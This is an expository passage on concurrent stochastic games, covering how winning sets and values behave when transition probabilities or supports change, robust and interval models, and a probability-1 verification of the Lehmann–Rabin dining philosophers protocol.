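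De Alfaro and colleagues note that a program's input only has to specify whether each transition probability is 0, 1 or something in between. Specifying which probabilities are positive is enough, since a probability is 1 exactly when every other next state has probability 0. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen say that researchers have studied qualitative analysis in many other kinds of game because of this robustness to modelling errors and the speed of the algorithms.

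It follows that a state with value 0 or 1 has the same value in every structurally equivalent game. A state with a value strictly between 0 and 1 still has a value in that range, but the theorem guarantees nothing more about it. In the four-state game, g is such a state:

| | q = 1/2 | q = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure winning set | {h} | {h} |
| Almost-sure winning set | {h, p} | {h, p} |
| Limit-sure winning set | {h, p} | {h, p} |
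| Positive winning set | {h, p, g} | {h, p, g} |
| Value of p | 1 | 1 |
| Value of g | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Chance from p with a fair coin between the throws | 1 | 1 |
| Chance from p with a jump one time in ten | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| Chance from p with all three moves equally likely | 0.75 | 0.5005 |

The last three rows assume that player 1 always gambles in g and that player 2 replies as well as she can. If player 1 only throws, he never enters g, so he doesn't need to know q. If he sometimes jumps, his chance of winning depends on q but is positive for both values.

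### Which strategies survive

Sure and positive winning are the easiest cases. Once both players fix their strategies, the same finite histories are possible in any two structurally equivalent games. Play reaches the target with positive probability if and only if some possible history ends there, and reaches it surely if and only if no possible play avoids it. A strategy that wins surely or positively in one game therefore does the same in the other, however much memory it uses.

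This is not true of almost-sure winning. Suppose each round begins with a coin toss that both players see, after which player 1 can wait or try for the target. A try succeeds with probability 1/2, and if it fails, the next round begins. Suppose he tries only when heads make up less than 50.5 per cent of the tosses so far. With a fair coin, the share of heads tends to 50 per cent, so he keeps trying and wins with probability 1. With a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the share stays at or above 50.5 per cent forever with positive probability, and then he never tries. His strategy therefore no longer wins almost surely, although he could still do so by trying in every round.

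Memoryless strategies don't have this problem. Fixing a memoryless strategy σ for player 1 gives a new game in which only player 2 has choices. When she plays b in state s, the possible next states are those in the support of δ(s, a, b) for some move a that σ plays with positive probability. So the supports of the new game depend only on the original supports and on which moves σ plays with positive probability in each state. The set of states from which σ wins almost surely is the almost-sure winning set of the new game, so by the theorem it also depends only on these.

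The uniform strategy on the moves that remain for player 1 after the almost-sure algorithm therefore wins almost surely in every structurally equivalent game. Any other fixed positive probabilities on those moves also work, so in p he can choose his throws with a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten.

Player 1's probabilities must be fixed, or at least stay above some positive number. If he throws left with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and otherwise throws right, player 2 can stand left every time and have a chance of about 0.289 of never being hit. The transition probabilities can also change from round to round, and the uniform strategy still wins almost surely if the supports stay the same and no positive probability falls below a fixed positive number.

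The average wait can change a great deal. Suppose a snowball thrown at the right window hits player 2 only with probability c and otherwise falls short. With a fair coin, player 1 waits 2/c rounds on average, which is four rounds for c = 1/2 and 2,000 for c = 1/1000.

Player 2's counting strategy for spoiling almost-sure winning also carries over, because it uses the sets the algorithm finds and a fixed list of waiting factors, and neither depends on the exact transition probabilities.

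For limit-sure winning, player 1 may have to retune his small probabilities. Consider a version of hide-or-run in which a snowball thrown at a hiding player sometimes rolls back to player 2. With probability w she loses it and play moves to safe, and otherwise play stays in hiding. If player 1 runs with probability r in every round, her best reply is to throw every time. He then reaches home with probability

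(1 − r)w / (r + (1 − r)w).

With r = 0.01 and w = 1/2, this is 0.98. With the same r and w = 1/1000, it is only 0.09, because she can usually throw many times before she loses the snowball. The state hiding is limit-sure winning in both games, but in the second game he has to reduce r to about 0.00002 to get back to 0.98.

The same applies to the general strategies of de Alfaro and colleagues, in which a move with label i > 0 has probability εⁱ. Structurally equivalent games have the same labels, but player 1's chance of escape also depends on the transition probabilities. If these are smaller, he needs a smaller ε. An engineer who knows a positive lower bound on the probabilities of all possible transitions can choose one ε small enough for every game that satisfies the bound.

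In the version with the rolling snowball, player 1 can also avoid retuning his strategy to w if he sees player 2's past moves. He runs with probability r until her first throw, and halves that probability after each throw. The chance that he ever runs as she throws is at most r + r/2 + r/4 + … = 2r, whatever w is. If she throws only finitely often, he eventually runs while she waits. If she keeps throwing, she eventually loses the snowball. So remembering past moves can let a single strategy work for all w, even though it doesn't change who wins.

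Retuning also requires a sufficiently fine source of randomness. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) studies players whose probabilities must be fractions with denominators no larger than some number b. With such strategies, the almost-sure and limit-sure winning sets coincide. For example, suppose b = 100 in the original hide-or-run game. In the first round where player 1 has a positive probability of running, that probability is at least 0.01. Player 2 can throw in that round, so player 1 can never guarantee a winning probability above 0.99.

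### How far the values can move

The value of g changed from 0.5 to 0.001 because q changed by almost 0.5. For structurally equivalent games, a small change in the probabilities has a small effect on the value. Solan (2000) proved this in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* for stochastic games with a payoff in every round. If the transition probabilities converge and the supports stay the same, the long-run values converge too.

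Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, turned this into an explicit bound. Let v and v′ be the values in two structurally equivalent games with n states, let ε be the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, and let η be the smallest positive transition probability in either game. Then for every state s,

|v(s) − v′(s)| ≤ (1 + ε/η)^(2n) − 1.

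Chatterjee takes η from the first game only, but converting a bound on differences into a bound on ratios requires the smaller of the two games' minimums. For instance, if a probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the ratio is 500, while 1 + 0.499/0.5 is less than 2. The choice of minimum hardly matters when the errors are small.

The bound compares ε with η because the same absolute error has more effect on a rare event. Suppose play moves from a state to the target with probability 0.001, to a trap with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays. The value is 1/2. If the first probability is really 0.002, the value is 2/3, although no transition probability differs by more than 0.001.

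The proof starts with games in which neither player has a choice. Consider a walker on four squares numbered 0 to 3, who starts on square 1, wants to reach square 3 and stops at either end. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of stepping right from squares 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ those of stepping left. Now draw one arrow out of each inner square, in all possible ways, and discard the drawing in which the two arrows form a cycle. The three remaining drawings have the products b₁b₂, b₁a₂ and a₁a₂, and only in the last do the arrows lead from square 1 to square 3. The probability of reaching square 3 is

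a₁a₂ / (b₁b₂ + b₁a₂ + a₁a₂),

which is 1/3 if every step has probability 1/2. Freidlin and Wentzell found such a formula for every finite Markov chain. It divides one sum of products by another, with no minus signs, and each product contains at most one factor per state.

The rest of the proof, for reachability games, takes four steps:

1. If no transition probability differs by more than ε, corresponding positive probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε/η. This step needs equal supports, since no finite factor turns 0 into a positive number.
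2. A product of at most n such probabilities changes by a factor of at most (1 + ε/η)ⁿ, and so does a sum of such products. The quotient of two such sums changes by a factor of at most K = (1 + ε/η)^(2n).
3. If both players fix memoryless strategies, the game becomes a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are weighted averages of those in the game, with the same weights in both games, so they too differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε/η.
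4. Let player 1 use a memoryless strategy that guarantees almost v(s) in the first game. Player 2 has a best reply in the second game that is also memoryless, so by the previous steps he still wins there with probability at least almost v(s)/K. Hence v′(s) ≥ v(s)/K, and the same argument works with the games exchanged.

Since no value is greater than 1, a factor of K means a difference of at most K − 1, which is the bound.

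Chatterjee proves it for parity games, which include reachability games. De Alfaro and Henzinger had already shown that the states of value 1 in these games depend only on the supports. Near-optimal strategies in parity games may need infinite memory, so the third step can't be applied directly. Chatterjee instead works with discounted games, where memoryless strategies are optimal, and lets the discount factors tend to 1. The older bounds for discounted games become useless in this limit, but Chatterjee's bound does not depend on the discount factors.

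The exponent is necessary. Solan claims in a preprint that if all probabilities change by less than some percentage, the payoffs for fixed strategies also change by less than that percentage. The walker on four squares is a counterexample. Raising the probability of a step to the right from 0.50 to 0.51 changes each probability by 2 per cent, but it raises the chance of reaching square 3 by 4 per cent, from 0.333 to 0.347. Raising the factor to a power, as Chatterjee does, fixes the argument, and the continuity theorem still holds.

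For a game with four states, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.002⁸ − 1, or about 0.016. In the four-state game, an error of 0.001 in q changes the value of g by only 0.001, so the bound is about sixteen times too large. With 100 states, η = 0.1 and the same ε, the bound is 1.01²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 6.3, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 in a game of this size, the engineer would need to know every transition probability to within about 0.000005.

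The ratios in the proof give a slightly stronger guarantee, though still a weak one. With 100 states, neither value is more than about 7.3 times the other, so they differ by at most 0.86.

The proof also shows that player 1 needs no retuning if the error is small enough. If a memoryless strategy is nearly optimal in one game, it wins with nearly the same probability in any structurally equivalent game that is close to it, and the value there is nearly the same too. For turn-based games, Chatterjee gives an explicit tolerance. A deterministic memoryless strategy that is optimal in one game loses at most γ in another if no transition probability differs by more than

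(η/2) · ((1 + γ/2)^(1/(2n)) − 1).

With n = 4, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, this is about 0.00016.

The corresponding question is open for stochastic games with general payoffs. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, points out that the near-optimal strategies in Solan's theorem may change with the transition probabilities, and asks whether one strategy could work for all sufficiently close games. The argument above relies on memoryless strategies, which are not always good enough when player 1 wants a high long-run average payoff.

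Continuity also helps when the probabilities are known exactly but are awkward to write down. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) translates a problem about risk-averse players into a reachability game whose transition probabilities may be irrational. It rounds these probabilities to nearby fractions with short denominators and uses a bound for structurally equivalent games to show that the rounding changes the values only slightly.

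### A random walk between two ends

A longer walk shows how a small error can add up. A walker starts 100 steps from each end of a line with 201 positions and stops when it reaches either end. The right end is the target. At every other position, the walker steps right with probability x and left with probability 1 − x. Neither player has a choice, so the value of a position is the chance of reaching the right end from there.

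Let h(i) be this chance from position i, counted from the left end, so that h(0) = 0 and h(200) = 1. Looking one step ahead gives

h(i) = x · h(i + 1) + (1 − x) · h(i − 1).

Rearranging gives h(i + 1) − h(i) = c(h(i) − h(i − 1)), where c = (1 − x)/x. Adding up these increases as a geometric series gives h(100) = 1/(1 + c¹⁰⁰). By symmetry, this is 1/2 for x = 0.50. For x = 0.51, c is about 0.961 and c¹⁰⁰ is about 0.018, so the chance rises to about 0.98.

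| Probability of a step right | Chance of reaching the right end | Estimate for tiny errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5001 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 0.5010 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| 0.5100 | 0.982 | 1.500 |

The last column comes from Chatterjee, who uses this kind of walk to show that the general bound has the right form for tiny errors. If the ends are n steps away on either side and the step probability is 1/2 + ε, the chance is about 1/2 + nε. Any general bound must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of states times the error. For ε = 0.01, the estimate gives an impossible probability of 1.5, and Chatterjee's bound is even further off, at more than 3,000. For ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.08, compared with a true change of 0.01.

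The qualitative sets are the same in every row. Only the right end is sure, almost-sure or limit-sure winning, and every position except the left end is positively winning. If both ends were targets, all 201 positions would be almost-sure winning for every x strictly between 0 and 1, although a walk from the middle would take 10,000 steps on average for x = 0.50 and about 4,820 for x = 0.51. These answers depend on the line being finite. On an endless line, changing x can also change the qualitative answer.

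Because the general bound is loose for large games, it is often better to compute the effect of an error in the particular game. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) let the modeller give an interval for each transition probability, and they compute the value for the worst choice within the intervals. They treat nature as an opponent who picks the probabilities. In a two-player game, nature has the same goal as player 2, which leaves an ordinary concurrent game to solve. He and Parker added the method to PRISM-games, a program for analysing stochastic games, and found that it took about as long as solving games with exact probabilities.

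If the walker's step probability could be anything from 0.49 to 0.51 at each position, the worst case would be 0.49 everywhere, and the guaranteed chance of reaching the right end would be 0.018. He and Parker require the lower limit on each possible transition's probability to be above zero. All the games within the intervals are then structurally equivalent, so running each qualitative algorithm once gives the winning sets for all of them.

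## Adding or removing a possible outcome

If two games have the same supports, they have the same winning sets, and a small error in the probabilities changes the values only slightly. Chatterjee uses a chain of two states, s₀ and s₁, to show that equal supports are necessary for this. Neither player has a choice. The target is s₁, and play that reaches it stays there. In one version, play that starts in s₀ stays in s₀. In the other, play in s₀ moves to s₁ with probability ε in each round and otherwise stays in s₀.

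Without the exit, play from s₀ never reaches the target. Adding the exit makes the probability of still being in s₀ after k rounds (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0. The value of s₀ therefore rises from 0 to 1, and s₀ becomes almost-sure winning, although no transition probability changes by more than ε. This holds for any ε > 0, however small.

The jump depends on play going on forever. Within N rounds, play leaves s₀ with probability at most Nε. If ε = 10⁻⁹ and each round takes a second, the average wait is almost 32 years. The chance of leaving on the first day is less than one in ten thousand, so somebody who watched the chain for a day would probably conclude that it has no exit.

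### A missed throw that may end the game

An extra outcome creates a guarantee in the chain, but it can destroy one in the four-state game. Player 1 won almost surely from the throwing state p because he could throw again after every miss. Suppose a missed throw now leads to the trap d with probability ε and back to p otherwise. This changes two supports from {p} to {p, d}.

If player 1 tosses a fair coin between the two throws, his probability y of reaching h satisfies

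y = 1/2 + (1 − ε)y/2,

which gives y = 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.001 this is 0.999. If ε is at most 1/3, player 2 can hold him to exactly this probability by tossing a coin between the windows. Each throw then hits her with probability 1/2 and ends in the trap with probability ε/2, and a jump wins with probability only 3/4. The value of p is therefore 1/(1 + ε), which is below 1 for every positive ε, so p is neither almost-sure nor limit-sure winning.

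The almost-sure algorithm finds this in its second pass. In the first pass it discards d and deletes the gamble in g, as before, but now it also deletes both throws, since either may miss and lead to d. Player 1 can then only jump in p and wait in g. If player 2 always stands left, a jump takes play to g, and play stays there. The second pass therefore discards p and g, and the answer is {h}.

An engineer who left this outcome out of the model would conclude that player 1 wins with probability 1. The true probability is about 0.001 lower, so testing might not reveal the mistake. Player 1 would win all of 1,000 test games with probability (1/1.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

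The value can fall much further in a longer game. Take the earlier game in which player 1 has to hit player 2 k times in a row and a miss sends him back to the start, and let each miss lead to a trap with probability ε. The value at the start is

1/(1 + (2ᵏ − 1)ε).

With ε = 0.001 this is 0.999 for k = 1, about 0.49 for k = 10 and below 0.001 for k = 20. Player 1 wins almost surely for every k without the extra outcome and for no k with it, so the qualitative answer doesn't show how much his chance of winning has fallen.

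### Which winning sets can grow or shrink

Let G and G′ be two games with the same states, moves and targets, and suppose that every support in G is contained in the corresponding support in G′. Then every positively winning state of G is also positively winning in G′.

The proof runs the backward computation on both games, starting each run from the target set. Suppose that after k rounds the set Wₖ for G is contained in the set W′ₖ for G′, and that the next round adds a state s for G. Then for every move b of player 2, player 1 has a move a such that the support of δ(s, a, b) contains a state in Wₖ. The corresponding support in G′ also contains that state, which is in W′ₖ, so s is in W′ₖ₊₁. By induction, the positive set of G is contained in that of G′.

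For sure winning, by contrast, adding possible outcomes can only shrink the winning set or leave it unchanged. A state joins the set when player 1 has a move after which every possible next state is already in it, and extra outcomes can only make that condition harder to meet.

Almost-sure winning combines the two conditions. Player 1 needs a chance of progress, which extra outcomes may provide, and he needs moves that are sure to stay among the safe states, which extra outcomes may take away. The four-state game changes in both directions:

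| Extra outcomes, each with a small positive probability | Almost-sure winning set |
|---|---|
| none | {h, p} |
| a missed throw leads to d | {h} |
| waiting in g leads to h | {h, p, g} |
| both of the above | {h, p, g} |
| a missed throw leads to d, and d leads back to p | {h, p, g, d} |

In the fourth row, player 1 should jump instead of throwing. The jump takes him to h or g, and in g he waits until play moves to h. The last row adds a repair, which makes the trap temporary. If a missed throw breaks something with probability ε and each later round repairs it with probability ρ, the coin-tossing strategy takes 2 + ε/ρ rounds on average to reach h from p. With ε = ρ = 0.001, that is three rounds. The positive set is {h, p, g} in the first four rows and also includes d in the last.

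The limit-sure winning set is the same as the almost-sure set in every row, so it too can grow or shrink.

There is also an asymmetry in the value. A very rare extra outcome can raise it suddenly, as in Chatterjee's chain, but can't lower it suddenly. Let v_N be the highest probability with which player 1 can guarantee reaching the target within N rounds. Suppose that the extra outcomes take a total probability of at most ε away from the old ones in every transition. The chance that any extra outcome occurs within N rounds is at most Nε, so the new value is at least

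v_N − Nε.

As N grows, v_N approaches the old value, so we can choose N to make v_N close enough to it and then choose ε to make Nε small. For the risky throw with ε = 0.001, taking N = 10 guarantees at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ − 0.01, or about 0.989.

A model that omits a sufficiently rare outcome may therefore greatly underestimate the value, but it can overestimate it only slightly. How rare the outcome must be depends on the game; for ten hits in a row, a probability of 0.001 is not small enough.

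### Do designers know what can happen?

Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume equal supports. A system's state consists of the values of many variables. A designer usually knows which of them can change in a given state, and only has to estimate the probabilities from observation. The model and the real system would then be structurally equivalent.

This is plausible when the outcomes follow from the design. If a program tosses a coin and branches on the result, both branches appear in its code, even if the random number generator is slightly biased. If a channel can only deliver or lose a message, an engineer can list both outcomes without knowing how often it loses one.

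The argument is weaker for faults, because a fault can produce outcomes that the design does not allow. A memory error can change a variable that the program leaves unchanged, and a power cut can stop the system in any state. Trials also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, although a single occurrence proves that it is possible. For example, an outcome with probability 0.003 has about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials.

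The outcomes seen in tests may be only part of the true support, but by the proof above, any state that is positively winning with those outcomes alone is positively winning in reality. For sure winning, the engineer should instead list every outcome that cannot be ruled out. If the list includes outcomes that never occur, the analysis may miss some surely winning states, but every state it finds is surely winning.

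For almost-sure winning, the engineer can use both lists. Player 1 must have a chance of progress through outcomes known to be possible, using moves that are safe against every outcome that might be possible. From every state that meets both conditions, choosing uniformly among the safe moves wins almost surely in every game whose supports lie between the two lists. In the four-state game, if it is uncertain whether a missed throw can lead to d and whether waiting in g can lead to h, only h meets both conditions.

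If a fault can shut the system down for good in every state, only the target states are in the almost-sure set. To get a more informative answer, designers may leave such faults out of the model and claim only that the system reaches its target with probability 1 if no fault occurs. This claim can still be used to bound the probability of winning when faults are possible. If a fault occurs with probability at most ε in each round, and player 1's strategy takes at most T rounds on average without faults, then the probability of a fault before the target is reached is at most εT. For the repeated throw, T = 2, so ε = 0.001 gives a winning probability of at least 0.998. For ten hits in a row, T = 2,046, so the same ε gives no guarantee because εT is greater than 1.

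### Models that allow a range of probabilities

A modeller can give a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. The qualitative answer then depends on whether the range includes 0. Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, studies chains whose ranges can include or exclude each endpoint. One example is Chatterjee's chain with an unknown exit probability. The answer also depends on whether that probability is fixed or may change from round to round.

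| Allowed exit probability | Chance of reaching s₁ if the exit probability is fixed | Chance of reaching s₁ if it can change every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, including both ends | 0 or 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1, excluding both ends | 1 | above 0, but may be below 1 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 1 | at least 0.001 in every round, so 1 overall |

In the middle row, the exit probability could start at 1/2 and halve every round, like the throwing probabilities in an earlier example. The support is then the same in every round, but play reaches s₁ with probability only about 0.71. Multiplying all these exit probabilities by a small enough positive number makes the probability of reaching s₁ as close to 0 as we like, but still positive. So if an opponent sets these exit probabilities, s₀ is positively winning but has value 0. This is impossible in the finite games discussed so far, where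 no positive transition probability can shrink towards 0.

A range that includes 0 can also allow many supports. If a state has three possible successors and each may have any probability from 0 to 0.6, the support can be any two of them or all three, but not just one, because its probability would have to be 1. With more successors, the number of possible supports can grow exponentially. Sproston avoids listing them and decides in polynomial time whether the chance of reaching the target is 0 or 1 for some or for all allowed choices. This works for both fixed and varying probabilities.

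### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process adds player 1's choices. After player 1 picks a move, an opponent called the environment sees it and picks the next state's distribution from an allowed set. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) finds the almost-sure winning states without assuming that all distributions in a set have the same support. It assumes only that each set is closed, which excludes the middle row of the table above.

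Their algorithm learns about the allowed distributions only by asking two yes-or-no questions about a state s and a set Y of states:

- Does player 1 have a move for which every allowed distribution gives Y a positive probability?
- Does the environment have, for every move of player 1, an allowed distribution that gives Y a positive probability?

A separate procedure, called an oracle, answers each question. The algorithm otherwise works in passes like the earlier one for almost-sure winning. It uses the first question to find the states where player 1 cannot win positively, and the second to find the states from which the environment can make play enter that first set with positive probability. With n states, it makes at most about n³ oracle calls.

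In Chatterjee's chain, the oracle has to detect whether the allowed distributions include one with exit probability 0. Suppose the estimated exit probability is 0.002, and a distribution is allowed if its absolute differences from the estimate, summed over both outcomes, are at most R. Lowering the exit probability to 0 changes each outcome's probability by 0.002, so it requires R to be at least 0.004. With R = 0.003, the exit probability is at least 0.0005 and play reaches s₁ almost surely. With R = 0.005, the environment can set the exit probability to 0 at every step, so that play never exits.

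If the environment can also add outcomes, then with any positive R it can send play from any state to any other with some small probability. If there is even one state from which it can keep player 1 away from the target, player 1 can win almost surely only from the target states. As Asadi and colleagues point out, many researchers therefore forbid outcomes outside the support of the estimate. The environment can still remove outcomes, but the modeller has to list all the possible ones in advance.

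Player 1 gains no advantage by hiding his move, because the environment moves after him. Asadi and colleagues prove that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide and that a memoryless deterministic strategy suffices, even when the environment can choose from infinitely many distributions.

The experiments covered slippery grids with up to 6,400 cells and standard models with up to 10,000 states. The new algorithm solved 426 of 432 problems within a minute each, compared with 81 for an older method that computes long-run averages. A third of the problems used a distance that the older method can't handle, but the new algorithm also solved 283 of the remaining 288. On the problems that both solved, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the older method took more than six. Some of the ranges were extremely wide, since a radius of 1.5 puts no limit on how far the probabilities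 can move in two of the three distances used.

In August 2026, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues extended this work to exact values in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*. They require linear inequalities to describe the allowed distributions. Once player 1 fixes a memoryless deterministic strategy, only the environment has choices left, and linear programming can find its best reply in polynomial time. The linear program treats probability as a flow through the states, and its variables are the expected number of visits to each state and uses of each transition. The qualitative algorithm must first identify the states with value 0 or 1.

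Their method then improves player 1's strategy step by step, switching to another move if it gives a higher value after one round. For some goals, this test can miss an improvement. Suppose player 1 wants to avoid a trap forever, and his strategy leaves a safe state for a gamble with value 1/2. Staying for one more round before gambling also has value 1/2, so staying does not pass the test, even though staying forever avoids the trap with certainty. To find such improvements, the method runs the almost-sure algorithm on groups of states with equal value.

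The method always finds the exact values, but it may need exponentially many steps. In tests with a two-minute limit, it handled inventory problems with about 1,200 states, while a translation into a turn-based game ran out of time at a few hundred. On the slippery grids, where each move has at most three outcomes, the translation was about ten times faster. The translation replaces each set of distributions with its corners, and there can be exponentially many corners, so the polynomial-time algorithm reported in November for turn-based games does not directly give one for robust Markov decision processes.

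### Robust concurrent games

In their January 2026 work on concurrent games, He and Parker take the stricter approach. Their ranges keep the probability of every possible outcome above zero, so the supports never change. This condition, known as graph preservation, keeps the repeated value updates tractable and removes some of the complications in the chain with an unknown exit. For games with opposed goals, He and Parker prove that nature, the opponent who picks the probabilities, gains nothing by changing them from round to round. The guaranteed value is also the same whether nature chooses before or after the players.

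The condition excludes a range such as 0 to 0.001, but how much this matters depends on whether the outcome helps or harms player 1. If a missed throw leads to the trap with probability between δ and 0.001, nature picks 0.001 and the value of p is 1/1.001, whether δ is zero or positive. If the exit in Chatterjee's chain has a probability between δ and 0.001, nature picks δ, so the guaranteed value is 1 for every positive δ and 0 for δ = 0. A modeller should therefore give a helpful outcome a positive lower limit only if there is good reason to think it can happen.

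He and Parker's experiments measure the effect of misjudged probabilities, not of omitted outcomes. They replaced each probability between 0 and 1 with a small interval around it, but left probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. In a model of radio transmission under jamming, allowing a change of 0.01 either way reduced the guaranteed probability of sending at least half the messages from 0.84 to 0.80 in one setting and from 0.77 to 0.71 in another. In the original four-state game, this procedure would vary q, the probability that the gamble succeeds, but would never let a missed throw lead to the trap.

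Learning the probabilities from data still requires assuming which outcomes are possible. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses repeated play to estimate the transition probabilities of games in which each player has their own goal. The algorithm surrounds each estimate with a range that shrinks as the data accumulate, but it takes the supports as given. With four states, 1,000 observations of a transition and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula allows a total distance of about 0.106 from the estimate. On its own, this range would allow an outcome that had never occurred to have a probability of up to about 0.05. The algorithm excludes such an outcome only because the modeller has declared it impossible.

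## Verifying a randomised protocol, shown by the dining philosophers

The dining philosophers are a standard test problem for programs that share resources. Several philosophers sit around a table, with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher thinks, sometimes gets hungry, and needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. He can pick up only one at a time and cannot take one from a neighbour. The philosophers stand for processors and the chopsticks for resources that two processors share. If every philosopher picks up his left chopstick and keeps it, nobody ever eats.

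Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, looked for a solution with no central memory or coordinator, in which all the philosophers run the same program from the same starting state.

No deterministic program works under these restrictions. Suppose a scheduler repeatedly goes around the table, letting each philosopher take one action per round. If they all start a round in the same state, they all take the same action. When they all reach to the same side, they reach for different chopsticks, so they don't interfere with each other and all end the round in the same state. If one of them were eating then, all of them would be, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick.

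Lehmann and Rabin break the symmetry with a coin. A hungry philosopher follows these steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the chopstick on that side is on the table, then lift it.
3. Check the other chopstick. If it is on the table, lift it and eat.
4. Otherwise put the first chopstick down and go back to step 1.

They prove that whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher, not necessarily the same one, eats later with probability 1. Some schedules starve all but one of them with probability 1. In a second, "courteous" version, a philosopher does not lift his first chopstick if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and has waited longer since the last meal. With that rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability 1.

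### The scheduler as player 2

To check the first version, we make player 2 the scheduler, who decides which philosopher acts next. Player 1 has no choices, because the philosophers follow their program and the coin tosses are random transitions. The target states are those in which somebody is eating. The game is then a Markov decision process, and the question is whether player 1 wins almost surely from every state with a hungry philosopher.

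As in the games so far, the scheduler sees everything that has happened, including earlier tosses, but she cannot see future ones. According to *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem*, the protocol is not correct against a scheduler who knows future tosses.

She also has to be fair, meaning she must wake every philosopher infinitely often. Otherwise she could win easily by waking only Aristotle while Plato holds the chopstick he is waiting for. Aristotle would find it taken every time, and nobody would eat. We therefore count any play in which she wakes some philosopher only finitely often as a win for player 1. To prevent eating, she now needs a confinement set in which she can keep play forever while still waking everyone infinitely often.

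Take a table with only Plato and Aristotle, both hungry. They face each other, so Plato's left chopstick is Aristotle's right. Each of them is in one of four stages:

- tossing: about to toss the coin;
- waiting: has chosen a chopstick but not yet lifted it;
- checking: holds the chosen chopstick and is about to check the other;
- returning: found the other one taken and is about to put his own down.

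The last three stages can involve either chopstick, so each philosopher has seven possibilities, which makes 49 pairs. Eight of these pairs are impossible because both philosophers would hold the same chopstick, which leaves 41 states besides the target. The following table shows that a fair scheduler cannot keep play in any of them.

| Row | State | Why she cannot keep play there |
|---|---|---|
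| 1 | Both have chosen the same chopstick, and neither is returning it | Whoever lifts it finds the other one free and eats |
| 2 | One is tossing, the other is waiting or checking | The toss may lead to row 1; without a toss, the other philosopher soon eats |
| 3 | Both are tossing | The first toss leads to row 2 |
| 4 | One is returning the chopstick that the other is waiting for | Putting it down leads to row 2 |
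| 5 | One is returning, the other is tossing | The toss may lead to row 4; putting the chopstick down leads to row 3 |
| 6 | Both are returning | Whoever puts his chopstick down first leads play to row 5 |
| 7 | They have chosen different chopsticks, and at most one is returning | Within a few steps somebody eats, or play reaches row 2 or row 6 |

"May lead" means "leads with positive probability". The scheduler cannot control a toss, so a confinement set that contains the toss must contain both outcomes. In a finite Markov decision process, if play never reaches the target, then with probability 1 the states and moves that occur infinitely often form a confinement set. No confinement set is left after row 7, so somebody eats with probability 1.

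The argument uses fairness only in rows 1 and 4, where the scheduler could otherwise keep waking a philosopher whose chopstick is taken. In *Randomized Dining Philosophers Without Fairness Assumption*, Duflot, Fribourg and Picaronny modify the protocol so that it does not need fairness. In their version, the scheduler cannot wake a philosopher whose next step would change nothing.

With more philosophers the proof is harder, because the neighbour holding a philosopher's second chopstick may himself be waiting for somebody else. Lehmann and Rabin look for two neighbours whose latest tosses point away from each other, so that the chopstick between them is the second choice of both. If both keep picking up chopsticks, at least one of them eats within two more tosses of his own with probability at least 1/2. Lehmann and Rabin show that unless somebody eats, such pairs keep appearing with probability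 1.

### Why any coin will do

The table uses the coin only in rows 2 and 5, and those rows require only that either side can come up. The result therefore holds for a coin that lands left with any fixed probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and Plato and Aristotle may use coins with different biases. The result fails at p = 0 and p = 1. For example, if the coin always lands left, the scheduler lets both philosophers lift their left chopsticks, check, put them down and start again, forever.

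For larger tables, Lehmann and Rabin's result for a fair coin extends to every other coin that can land on both sides. This follows from invariance under equal supports once we add fairness to the graph test. The fairness condition concerns only which philosophers the scheduler wakes, so it doesn't involve the probabilities.

### How verification with probability 1 arose

Proofs about such protocols are easy to get wrong, so a mechanical check was attractive. Lehmann and Rabin described their proof as "only the last one in a sequence of incorrect proofs" and added that they hoped it was correct. Rabin's 1982 randomised algorithm for mutual exclusion turned out to violate one of its requirements under a certain schedule.

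Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a group of randomised processes with finitely many states to reach a set of goal states with probability 1 under every fair schedule. They pointed out that their method depends only on which transitions are possible, not on the probabilities. They also showed that, in their model, no fully symmetric randomised protocol can both prevent two processes from being in a critical section at the same time and ensure that every process gets its turn.

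Designers often want to check more than whether a program reaches a goal, for instance that a reply follows every request. Temporal logic can express such requirements about the order of events. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, checked them on what he called concurrent Markov chains, where a scheduler chooses the next step in some states and the step is random in the others. His general method took time triply exponential in the length of the requirement. He had also proposed a faster method, but later found an error in it.

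Ten years later, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, reduced the time to doubly exponential in the requirement and quadratic in the program, and proved that the double exponential is unavoidable. Requirements tend to be short and programs long, so this bound is less bad than it sounds.

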